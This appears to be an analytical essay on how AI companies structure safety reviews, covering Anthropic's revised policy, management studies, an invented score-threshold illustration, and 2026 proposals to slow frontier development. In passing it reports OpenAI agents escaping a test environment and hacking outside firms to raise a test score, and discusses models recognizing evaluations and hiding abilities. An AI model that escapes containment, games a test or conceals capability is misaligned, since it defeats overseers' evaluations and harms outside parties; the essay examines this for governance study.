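Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, had no part in writing the policy, and their first reaction to it was "rather negative". By March 2026 they had come to prefer it to the alternatives. They thought that Anthropic had three options once it could no longer expect to meet its own standards:

- It could keep the pause commitment and actually pause, fall behind, and by its own account lose its ability to do safety research.
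- It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause to carry on, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the existing risk even if they added a lot.
- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer other measures in its place.

They judged the last option best because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep.

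They also liked some of what Anthropic offered in return. Companies can run dangerous models internally long before releasing them, and the Risk Reports cover such models when they pose significant extra risk. Anthropic also has to explain in the reports why it decided to go ahead. The Roadmap contains definite near-term goals. Anthropic kept all its existing protections and promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's better ones if it could do so at a similar cost.

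Williams and Freund's remaining worries are mostly that Anthropic checks its own work and that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing anything in exchange. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and version 3.0 required an independent review only in narrow circumstances. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request one.

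Their list of options leaves out the less demanding promises they suggest, which makes the choice look starker than it was. The temptation they see in the escape clause also remains. Anthropic can still defend a release partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from other companies' models, although its board and the trust must then approve the report.

### Freedom to do nothing

Karnofsky concedes the most obvious objection to his approach, that the freedom it gives a company to do the right thing also lets the company do nothing. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap but doesn't require them to be good, so another company could adopt the same text and publish short documents with no useful content.

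He replies that outsiders can compare what companies publish. If Anthropic's reports are good, readers will ask why another company's are not. He used to hope that companies would compete over the wording of their policies, and that the wording would then improve their behavior. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do good work first, and other companies to copy the visible parts. He accepts that this won't work at a company where nobody cares about safety. He thinks no policy could pass the LeCun test today, because nobody understands the risks well enough to write rules that would make an indifferent company safe.

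In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive gives an example of how such pressure might work (Amodei, 2026). He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own strategy, which can only work for practices that recruits know about.

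Readers also need other companies' explanations for comparison, but in March 2026 Williams and Freund found no other leading company that explained its decisions in the same structured way. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) at least gives critics a detailed argument to examine. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend, divides the argument into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes.

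Anthropic was also candid in its August report about an embarrassing lapse. It disclosed that it had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own February verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A company trying to write an empty report would have left that out. However, the filters were the old policy's main success, and the company still regarded them as a success throughout the eleven-month lapse.

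Secrecy limits the comparison most where the stakes may be highest. Anthropic gave reviewers extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and let them publish their overall conclusions about risk. But it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public can compare such conclusions across companies but can't check how they were reached. Karnofsky cites competition as a reason to drop the pause and hopes public scrutiny will replace it, but competition also weakens that scrutiny.

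Anthropic has since used its discretion to act cautiously. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. No incident prompted the delay, and no published rule required it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

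The delay is good evidence that a company without a pause commitment will sometimes act. But nobody could have relied on it beforehand, so it could not have pushed staff to prepare as Kydland and Prescott's argument requires. The executives who chose it can also end it whenever they like. The delay also makes the argument from competition look less absolute. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic gave them up anyway, though the old policy might have required it to give up years.

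## The case for a few firm rules with judgment between them

A company can settle in advance who decides on a release, by what date, and what happens if nobody decides, and still let its experts choose how to test the model. People who favor this mixture accept Karnofsky's point that nobody can write next year's tests today, but also that a decision left entirely to judgment tends to favor the company's commercial interests. So they would set firm rules for the parts of the process that require little forecasting and leave the rest to judgment. Their best-known evidence comes from computer companies in the 1990s.

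### Six computer businesses

Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The Art of Continuous Change*, studied nine business units, each in a different computer firm, between 1993 and 1995, when the internet was unsettling the industry. They conducted 81 interviews and sat in on meetings when they could. For the paper, they compared the three units best at developing several products at once with the three worst, leaving out the middle three. Each strong unit had a weak counterpart with a similar strategy.

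On average, the strong units had more than 90% of their projects on schedule and on time for the market. At NewWave, the paper's name for one weak unit, all six projects were late.

The strong units had quite a few firm rules, though Burns and Stalker's work might lead us to expect them to be organic. A named manager was responsible for each product's profits, and the same manager or another was responsible for its definition and schedule. Managers ranked every project on an explicit list, and at the unit called Cruising, anyone who wanted to move a project above the cut-off had to displace another one. New products followed at regular intervals, every 18 months at Titan and every 24 at Midas. Within these rules, developers were almost entirely free in how they did the design work. Cruising had scrapped an earlier, highly structured design process, and one of its developers said, "We fiddle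 right up until the very end."

Two of the weak units, Saturn and Wanderer, had far more procedure than this. They divided projects into small tasks with specifications and checkpoints at every stage, yet nobody was responsible for the product as a whole. One manager described the attitude: "If it fits the specs, meets the spec, then it's good." A Saturn product sold a tenth of what the unit expected because nobody had checked whether the market had changed. NewWave had the opposite problem. Its staff took pride in breaking rules, two groups each thought they were in charge of defining the products, and a vice president would walk down the hall and tell developers to add things.

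Saturn and Wanderer had plenty of checkpoints but no owner, which shows the danger of judging a safety framework by how many checkpoints it has.

The regular intervals mattered too. Midas once broke its 24-month rhythm to answer a competitor with an extra product. This tied up people needed on the main product, which came out late, and the sales staff struggled to explain the difference between the two. Managers vowed never to do it again. Brown and Eisenhardt argue that a fixed date gives people a regular occasion to reconsider what they are doing, whereas a process that waits for an event tends to react to failure. A safety review every few months has the same advantage over one that begins when a model crosses a threshold, because the latter can't start until someone notices the crossing and admits it.

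This is thin evidence for a general rule, though. It compares three units with three others, chosen because they were extremes, and it measures success largely by what their own managers said about schedules and markets. It did not measure harm to outsiders. The mixture of firm responsibilities and free design was also not enough by itself. According to a footnote, the middling units ran their current projects with the same mixture as the best ones, but fell short in moving from one project to the next and in running cheap experiments about the future. Midas, for example, gave trial products to teams of five to ten developers, while a main product took forty. For an AI company, the equivalent of these experiments might be small, early studies of dangers that no current model poses.

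Davis and colleagues, including Eisenhardt, later described the evidence for moderate structure as modest and mostly drawn from case comparisons like this one, although simple rules also did well in many of their simulated environments. They add that fixing some things has a practical benefit, because improvising takes more attention than following a rule. A safety team that has to argue about who is in charge has less attention left for the model.

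### Rules for testers and rules for executives

Whether a rule works also depends on how it affects the people who follow it. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) tried to explain why studies of written procedures disagreed so badly. Some found that procedures left employees alienated and more likely to quit, while others found that employees with more procedures felt less stress because they knew what their job was. Adler and Borys concluded that researchers had focused on the number of rules and neglected the kind. Enabling rules help people master their work, while coercive rules are meant to force effort and compliance from people whom management does not trust.

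They took the idea from the design of machines. In the 1970s Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that people simply walked away from paper jams. Xerox had hoped to build a foolproof copier, but it eventually redesigned its machines so that users could see how they worked and clear the jams themselves. Adler and Borys look for similar qualities in a procedure:

- **Repair:** people can fix a problem when the procedure breaks down, and the breakdown leads to a better procedure.
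- **Internal transparency:** they know the reasons behind the rule.
- **Global transparency:** they can see where their own task fits into the whole.
- **Flexibility:** they can depart from the usual steps when the case calls for it.

In one reported case, a company's engineers were under time pressure and secretly skipped steps in the procedure for changing a design. A task force found that some of the steps were unnecessary in some cases. It wrote four versions of the procedure, with guidance on which to use, and the engineers could then take the shortcuts openly.

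Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard covered insiders. If the policy had stated which thefts it was meant to prevent and why, they would have had a basis for settling the question. A known way to challenge a requirement might also have brought the problem up sooner.

Adler and Borys think enabling rules work only where employees share the organization's goal. A biologist who tests a model for dangerous abilities probably wants the right answer, and a good manual will help her find it. An executive who has promised investors a new model by the summer may want a particular answer. Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that a rule should bind him whether or not he finds it helpful. A company therefore needs enabling rules for the people who investigate a model's dangers and plain constraints on the people who can release it.

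Enabling and coercive procedures are hard to separate in practice. One company built a tracking system to make its design changes easier to follow, and within months some managers were using it to push their own engineers and disparage rival departments. A senior manager had to insist that procedures be "used as tools, not weapons." Adler and Borys also left their theory about employees' attitudes for others to test. Adler later argued that employees typically experience bureaucracy as enabling and coercive at the same time.

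### Departments that face different problems

Burns and Stalker mostly compared one firm with another. In *Organization and environment*, Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) looked inside firms and asked whether all departments should work the same way. They started with six plastics makers in the chemical industry, then added two food companies and two container makers.

In each company they compared the production, sales and research departments, using questionnaires and interviews with senior executives. They rated how uncertain each department's environment was by asking how clear its information was, how well people understood cause and effect, and how long it took to learn whether a decision had worked. They then measured how much the departments differed in the formality of their structure, their goals, how far ahead they looked, and whether people cared more about the task or about getting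 along.

In the plastics firms, production had the most predictable work and the most formal structure, and research had the least of both. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast about classic management studies, the companies that did best economically had departments that differed as their surroundings required but still worked closely together. This is difficult because departments that think differently find it harder to agree. The best plastics firms made particular people or teams responsible for coordination and argued out their disagreements openly. Container makers had a much steadier business, so their departments could be more alike and ordinary managers could coordinate them.

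Ten companies is a small sample, and the ratings of uncertainty came from executives' impressions. Prosperity may also be partly a cause of good coordination, if prosperous firms find it easier to pay for. Still, the study gives a more useful answer than saying a whole company should be "loose" or "strict".

An AI company could ask Lawrence and Lorsch's three questions about each hazard it faces. With biological weapons, it knows roughly what harm to look for, and it can find out within hours whether a new jailbreak gets past a filter. A settled procedure suits this hazard, with the same trials for every model, set dates and a list of required protections. With misalignment, researchers disagree about what would count as evidence, and they may learn that they were wrong only after the damage is done. A fixed list of tests would probably measure the wrong things, so investigators need freedom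 to follow up strange behavior and change their methods halfway through.

Coordination matters even more in AI safety than it did in the plastics firms, because one team's discovery can invalidate another team's result. Suppose the misalignment researchers find that a model can tell when it is being tested. The biology team's reassuring score may now be worthless, but a settled biology procedure would not prompt anyone to recheck it. Someone has to tell the biology team and have the authority to reopen the result.

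A company can abuse this arrangement by calling a hazard poorly understood to get fewer constraints, and the least understood hazards may well be the worst. The looser structure should therefore cover only how staff investigate a danger. The requirement that a named person approve the release should be at least as firm for misalignment risks as for biological ones.

### Illustration: a score of 48% against a limit of 50%

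Suppose that a company tests whether its new model can solve problems from a dangerous kind of laboratory work. It regards any model that can solve more than 50% of such problems as dangerous. The new model scores 48%, with a margin of error of five points either way. (All the numbers are invented.)

We would expect a margin of that size from about 380 separate questions. With another set of equally hard questions, the same model might have scored 45% or 52%. If the testers had no particular expectation beforehand, a score of 48% leaves about a 22% chance that the model's true rate is above the limit. That figure accounts only for luck in the choice of questions. The chance is higher if the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or if the model recognized the test and held back.

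**A fixed gate** would release the model because its score of 48% is below the 50% limit. That is the best outcome if the model is safe, but if it is dangerous, the public gets it without extra safeguards. A supporter of gates could reasonably object that this gate is badly designed, and that the whole margin of error should have to fall below the limit, which would require a score of 45% or less. But this stricter gate would stop a safe model with a true rate of 48% almost nine times out of ten.

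**Under open judgment**, executives consider the score along with everything else they know. If a tester points out that the model failed only on small slips that a patient user could correct, the executives might hold back a dangerous model that the first gate would have released. But with the costs in the earlier calculation, a 22% chance of danger is enough to justify filters and far too little to justify a pause, so if the filters don't exist yet, the model is released without them. If the model is safe, they may release it the next day, or spend weeks in meetings because nobody has to decide.

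In a mixed process, the company has set a warning level of 40%. Any score above that starts a review, and a safety officer with no responsibility for sales has 30 days to decide whether to release the model. The model stays in-house unless the officer signs a written case for release by then.

The testers choose how to use the 30 days. They could write about 1,500 new questions, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many. They could also study how the model failed and look for signs that it recognized the test. If the model's true rate is 52%, the larger test will probably give a range of about 49.5% to 54.5%. The officer can't show that the model is below the limit, so it stays in-house until the company has suitable safeguards. If the true rate is 46%, the range will be about 43.5% to 48.5%, and the company releases the model a month late. The process does worse with a safe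 model at 49%, because even the larger test probably won't show that it is below the limit, and the default will keep it in-house.

| Process | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gate at 50% | Goes out without extra safeguards | Goes out on time |
| Gate at 45% | Stays in-house | Stays in-house, perhaps for a long time |
| Open judgment | Stays in-house only if someone spots the danger and a delay seems worth the cost | Goes out at once, or waits while executives talk |
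| Mixed process | Usually stays in-house, unless it hid its ability | Goes out about a month late, or waits if the new tests are unclear |

The default and the deadline depend on each other. Without the default, people who want to release the model could let the 30 days run out. The default makes them lose money while the question is open, which gives them a reason to pay for good tests. Without the deadline, a nervous officer could wait indefinitely, and the other executives would soon have a strong case for abolishing the review. Other fields use similar combinations. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report warning signs of disease within a set time even if they are unsure what the signs mean. Emergency command systems fix who is in charge but leave many of the tactics open.

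A warning level also eases the problem that Karnofsky described, in which staff avoid a finding because its consequences would be too severe. Admitting that a score is above 40% leads to a month of work, which is much easier to accept than an indefinite pause. The pressure returns on day 30, but by then it falls on one person who has better evidence and must give reasons in writing.

The warning level can also be wrong. A model that hides its ability and scores 35% will never trigger the review. Open judgment has an advantage here, because a worried researcher can raise the alarm whatever the score. The company could keep that advantage by letting any senior tester start a review. As models improve, every new one will score above 40%, and the review will become a routine delay. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger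 that is too lax lets harm build up unnoticed. Someone will have to keep moving the warning level, and each move will raise suspicion that the company is lowering its standards.

### Following the procedure badly

The company in the illustration could obey all of its firm rules and learn nothing, because the dates and signatures they require are as easy to supply as they are to specify in advance. The officer could sign two vague pages on the last afternoon. The testers could repeat the original test three times and report only the lowest score, which would be under 50% about half the time even if the model's true rate were 52%.

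Adler and Borys saw this happen at a company that was proud of its new international quality certificate. Engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them. Managers said the signatures would help them trace problems, but workers thought the real purpose was to protect the managers, and they quietly worked around the rules. Adler and Borys also discuss what the sociologist Alvin Gouldner called mock bureaucracy, in which everyone ignores a rule, as workers and managers both did with no-smoking rules in the 1950s. They expect more of it in organizations that have no demanding customers or competitors to keep them in touch with reality. Safety reviews are very vulnerable to this because most models would do no catastrophic harm even if nobody reviewed them, so a company can review them carelessly for years and see no bad result.

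A company can partly address this by setting firm rules for some of the substance too. It can require its testers to list their tests before running them and to report every score, which would rule out the trick with the three tests. It can also require the officer to set out the strongest evidence against release and reply to any tester who disagrees. None of these rules requires knowing what future models will be like.

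Someone still has to judge whether the replies to these requirements are good. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance for specified emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, and an empty plan would be easier to spot next to a serious one. An organization that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond. The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha expects companies to resist written triggers because they limit what managers can do under competitive pressure.

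Fixed gates and private discussions can conceal bad work too, but the mixed process at least leaves a document with a name and date on it that critics can examine. The 30-day period may be a more serious weakness. Testers can write a better biology exam in a month, but they may need far longer to find out whether a model is concealing what it can do. The default would then keep the model in-house for months, and executives would be tempted to drop the rule, as they are with any other pause.

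## The case for slowing the pace to suit the process

Supporters of gates, judgment or a few firm rules all ask how a company should cope with models that arrive quickly, while others question whether the models have to arrive so quickly. If a safety team needs six months to study a model but gets ten weeks, the company can change the team's methods or give the team more time.

### Managers who choose their surroundings

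The idea that managers can control what their organization has to cope with is old. James Thompson argued in *Organizations in Action* (1967) that every organization has a technical core, the work it exists to do, and that this work goes best when nothing disturbs it. Managers therefore try to shield it. They stockpile materials so that a late delivery doesn't stop production. They smooth out demand, as a power company does by charging less at quiet times. They forecast the changes they can't smooth out, and as a last resort they ration, as a hospital does when it makes non-urgent patients wait for a bed.

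A company that treated safety testing as its core could do much the same. It could space out its models evenly, or hold a new one until the testers had finished with the last. But AI companies exist mainly to train and sell models, and a manager shielding that work will see a safety review as a disturbance. Slowing development to suit the testers would mean protecting testing from the pressures of development, which is the reverse of the usual practice.

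John Child objected more broadly to contingency theory in *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance* (1972). He thought its supporters wrote as if the environment dictated an organization's structure, when the people in power have choices about both. They decide which markets to enter or leave, and in a large firm they can influence their markets. They may also accept somewhat worse performance to keep an arrangement they prefer. So if structure and environment don't fit, managers can change either one.

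Executives at an AI company partly decide the pace of its new models, though that pace looks fixed to the company's safety team. Anthropic's recent training delay, for example, gave its testers more time. But executives can set the pace only for their own company, and much of the argument about the proposals made in 2026 concerns that limit.

### From an open letter to a waiting period

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).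 They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

By September, Anthropic's chief executive thought that point had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, OpenAI had revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

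Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to halt training.

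He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when others first proposed one. The models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic added the pace of AI development to its Frontier Safety Roadmap on October 19. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company reasoned that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research. It aims to publish a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it has not. This goal does not commit Anthropic to any particular speed. Roadmap dates can also change. In May, Anthropic (2026) postponed the first phase of a security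 research project by four and a half months to free people for work it considered more valuable.

On November 30 Amodei outlined a law. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed outside testers would examine the models, with power to block training or release.
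- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. It could still release the model and use older models to build the next one. The wait is meant to keep companies well short of the point where AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

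The last two principles, a waiting period and capability thresholds, are very different kinds of rule. Lawmakers can set a waiting period without knowing what the next model will be able to do, although someone has to judge whether that model is "significantly" more capable. The thresholds are fixed gates, which are difficult to write in advance. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, its chief executive asked Congress for a version that would bind everyone.

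OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar idea on the same day. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the two proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each limit.

### Illustration: a 26-week study and a new model every 10 weeks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thorough safety study takes 26 weeks and a company finishes a new model every 10 weeks. Researchers start studying a model the day it is ready. The company finishes newer models in weeks 10 and 20, so when the researchers report in week 26, their results describe a model two generations old.

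Suppose a waiting period adds its full length to every generation. A 60-day wait would then add about 8.6 weeks to each one, and a 90-day wait about 12.9 weeks.

| Wait | Weeks between models | Age of the result when it arrives | Longest study that would finish before the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Two generations | 10 weeks |
| 60 days | 18.6 | One generation | 18.6 weeks |
| 90 days | 22.9 | One generation | 22.9 weeks |

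Either wait makes the result more current by one generation, and the extra 30 days don't improve on that. The company would have to wait more than 16 weeks (112 days) to get a result before the next model arrived.

Faster testing could achieve as much as waiting. With no wait, cutting a study by about a quarter, to a little under 20 weeks, would leave its results one generation old, the same as with either waiting period. Cutting it to less than 10 weeks would make the results current. A company can speed up its testing alone without losing ground to anyone, but it can't speed up every study. Analysts can score answers faster by adding computers, while a trial that follows novices through months of laboratory work still takes months. If AI sped up model building and testing equally, results would stay two generations old. They fall further behind when model building speeds up and the slow,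 human parts of testing do not.

The two remedies also work together. With a 90-day wait, the researchers would have to cut only a little over three weeks from the study to finish before the next model. Finding out whether a model is safe before it helps build that next model would be harder, because the study would have to fit inside the wait itself. The researchers would have to shorten it by half for a 90-day wait and by two-thirds for a 60-day one.

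The table overstates the benefit of the waiting period, because the proposed law would not stop work on the next model. Suppose developers work at 80% of their usual speed when they have to use the older model. In a 60-day wait they would complete nearly seven of the ten weeks' work, and the next model would arrive after 11.7 weeks instead of 18.6. With a 90-day wait it would arrive after 12.5 weeks, before the wait ended. In both cases the safety study would still be two generations out of date. The wait helps only if the newest model greatly speeds up research, which is the situation Amodei fears.

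### Fourteen days

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, during which safety and security staff may use the new model. Even if the wait delayed every generation by the full two weeks, models in the illustration would arrive every 12 weeks and the study would still be two generations old. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes his choice of 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 he recommended, to pressure from investors and competitors.

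In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost absurd. He supposes that AI will become unstoppable after six more generations of models, so a 14-day wait for each would give humanity 84 extra days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

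If we again assume six waits, 60 to 90 days each would add up to between 360 and 540 days. That is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, so his proposed law, unlike his company's experiment, is roughly in proportion to the problem as he describes it. But this total again depends on each wait delaying the next model by its full length, and nobody knows whether six is the right number.

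A delay also has to produce something. Amodei says that postponing the training run helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company could have assigned people to that work without a delay, but the delay made them easier to spare.

### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded to the September call by telling the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks objected to what they wanted from the government. He accused them of seeking an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and of wanting an approval process to replace product liability, which he thinks already disciplines them.

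Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Audits and risk assessments cost a company about the same whether it has a million customers or a thousand. He argued that big laboratories can absorb these costs, but the many businesses that make small custom models can't.

Amodei's plan would exempt those businesses if lawmakers applied it only near the frontier. It would still burden a newcomer that was catching up with the leaders, which the leaders might welcome. The charge applies less to the waiting period, because companies with models well behind the frontier would not have to wait. The rule would therefore slow the leaders and help others catch up.

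Sacks's alternative is liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause. But courts can award damages only after the harm is done, and a company can't pay damages that exceed what it owns. Amodei wants to keep liability in full and add regulation to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points.

People who want strict regulation worry about regulatory capture too. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. That is a good reason to have someone else write them, but it doesn't bear on whether slower development would be safer.

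### Rivals who keep going

The other main objection is that a company that slows down alone mainly helps its competitors. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment because of this objection. Amodei wants a law because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

Some rivals have sounded more willing to slow down than skeptics expected. Earlier in the year, Scientific American quoted an objection to a previous Anthropic proposal, that Elon Musk "would never slow down". In September Musk backed the direction of Amodei's plan, as did Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Altman also said that July's security breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. But endorsing a slowdown is easy while nobody has to carry it out. The accord the companies signed at the White House on September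 29 is voluntary, and VandeHei and Allen note that Congress had still passed no law eleven weeks after the call.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If a waiting period added its full 60 to 90 days to every generation and China did not slow down, that lead would be gone after two to six generations. As recently as May, Anthropic's roadmap called for policies that would not slow democracies relative to autocracies. Amodei answers that the United States can hold China back in other ways, chiefly by tightening chip export controls, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

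The more a wait delays each model, the more of the lead it would use up. In the version of the illustration where developers carry on at 80% speed, each generation takes only about two weeks longer, so a six-month lead would last for ten generations or more. But safety researchers also gain only those two weeks. A waiting period gives any rival that ignores it as much extra time as it gives the researchers.

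Cheating would also be easier to hide than under a rule about releases. Everyone can see when a company launches a model, but only insiders know whether its researchers used that model to improve the next one. This is partly why Amodei's plan begins with evaluators inside the companies. He describes them as the key to verifying any promise about pace, but no Chinese developer has to let them in.

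## Does speed or unpredictability decide how much structure works?

If AI companies slowed down, their safety teams would have more time for each model, but they might still not know what to look for. In a computer simulation, Davis and colleagues found that unpredictability, but not speed, changed how much structure a firm should have. If the same is true of AI safety, rapid improvement in a company's models doesn't by itself justify a loose process. However, the simulated firms were pursuing business opportunities, and some parts of the simulation apply to safety much better than others.

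### Ones, zeros and question marks

In the simulation, each opportunity is a string of ten features, each a 1 or a 0. The firm responds with ten actions, also 1s and 0s. If enough actions match the features, the firm captures the opportunity and earns a payoff.

The firm's rules fix some of its actions in advance. The rule 0?1?10???0, for example, fixes five actions and leaves the other five to improvisation, where the program replaces each question mark with a random 1 or 0. Davis and colleagues define the amount of structure as the number of fixed actions, so this rule has a structure of 5. In one of their examples, improvisation turns the rule into 0111100110. If the opportunity is 0110101010, seven of the ten actions match, so the firm succeeds if the opportunity requires six correct actions and fails if it requires eight.

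Improvising uses up attention, and the firm has 2,800 units of it in each time step. Checking a rule against an opportunity takes one unit, each fixed action takes one, and each improvised action takes ten. With three fixed actions, an attempt takes 74 units, so the firm can make 37 attempts per step. With nine, an attempt takes 20 units, so it can make 140. More structure therefore lets a firm try much more often, but in less varied ways. Opportunities vanish after about 20 steps on average, so a slow firm misses some of them.

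Besides velocity and unpredictability, the program can vary complexity (the number of actions that must be correct) and ambiguity (measured here as the share of features the firm misperceives).

Unpredictability depends on how evenly the features divide between 1s and 0s. It is measured by entropy, U = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0.72 when 80% of the features are 1s and reaches its maximum of 1 when half are. The firm's rules contain the same share of 1s as the opportunities, so with an 80% share, a fixed action is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). With an even split, it is right half the time, the same as a random guess. Improvisation's only remaining advantage is then that a firm that fails can guess differently next time, while a wrong fixed action stays wrong whenever the firm uses that rule.

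Each run lasts 200 time steps, and the firm's score is the total payoff from everything it captures. Because scores depend so much on chance, Davis and colleagues averaged 50 runs for each point on their basic curve and 30 for each point in their comparisons between environments.

### What changed the best amount of structure

On the basic curve, firms did best with three fixed actions out of ten. Three of the four kinds of change made no difference to the best amount of structure, although researchers had generally expected every kind to favor less.

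| Kind of change | Values compared | Best amount of structure | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 0.6 and 1.4 new opportunities per step | Same | Better when opportunities arrive faster |
| Complexity | 4 and 8 correct actions | Same | Worse when more actions have to be correct |
| Ambiguity | 0% and 20% of features misperceived | Same, but a wider range does almost as well | Lower peak when ambiguity is high |
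| Unpredictability | 0.72 and 1 | Lower when unpredictability is high | Falls sharply on both sides of the peak when unpredictability is high |

Fixed actions are useful when opportunities have a pattern that a rule can match. The pattern stays the same when opportunities arrive faster, so the firm gains nothing by dropping rules. Rules lose their advantage if the pattern disappears. Davis and colleagues got consistent results when they tried many other values for each kind of change, but their simulation counts structure in whole actions, so it could miss a small shift.

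They also found that too little structure hurt performance more than too much. A firm with too many rules at least saves attention, which it can use for further attempts. But this result is partly due to how they measured it. They drew a line from the peak to each end of the scale and compared the slopes. With the peak at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, the left line covers two steps and the right line covers seven, so the left side would count as steeper even if firms did equally badly at both ends.

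Their analysis of mistakes may matter more for safety. They counted the wrong actions in each attempt, at nine levels of structure and three levels of unpredictability. In predictable surroundings, adding structure reduced the average number of errors and eliminated the very bad attempts. In highly unpredictable surroundings, firms made mistakes of all sizes, including very large ones, whether they relied more on rules or on improvisation.

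### The formula

Davis and colleagues added a formula to explain these results. Efficiency rises with the amount of structure, x, but each extra rule adds less than the one before, so they model efficiency as ln(x). Flexibility falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so they model it as 1/x. A firm needs both, so they multiply the two to get ln(x)/x.

Unpredictability, u, enters the formula twice. It brings more varied opportunities, which adds ln(u)/x. It also makes both rules and improvisation less effective, which divides the whole expression by u. Performance is then P = ln(ux)/(ux), which peaks where ln(ux) = 1. The best amount of structure is therefore x = e/u, where e is about 2.72. If unpredictability doubles, the best amount of structure halves.

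| Structure, with u = 1 | Performance | Loss compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Half the best amount (1.36) | 0.226 | 39% |
| Best amount (2.72) | 0.368 | None |
| Twice the best amount (5.44) | 0.311 | 15% |

The percentages are the same for any value of u, because the formula depends only on u multiplied by x. A manager who trusted the formula and was unsure how much structure to use should therefore err toward too much. But the formula is a weak basis for that decision, because Davis and colleagues chose its functions to reproduce the shape of their simulated curves and rejected straight-line versions because they didn't. The 39% and 15% illustrate that shape and were not measured in real firms.

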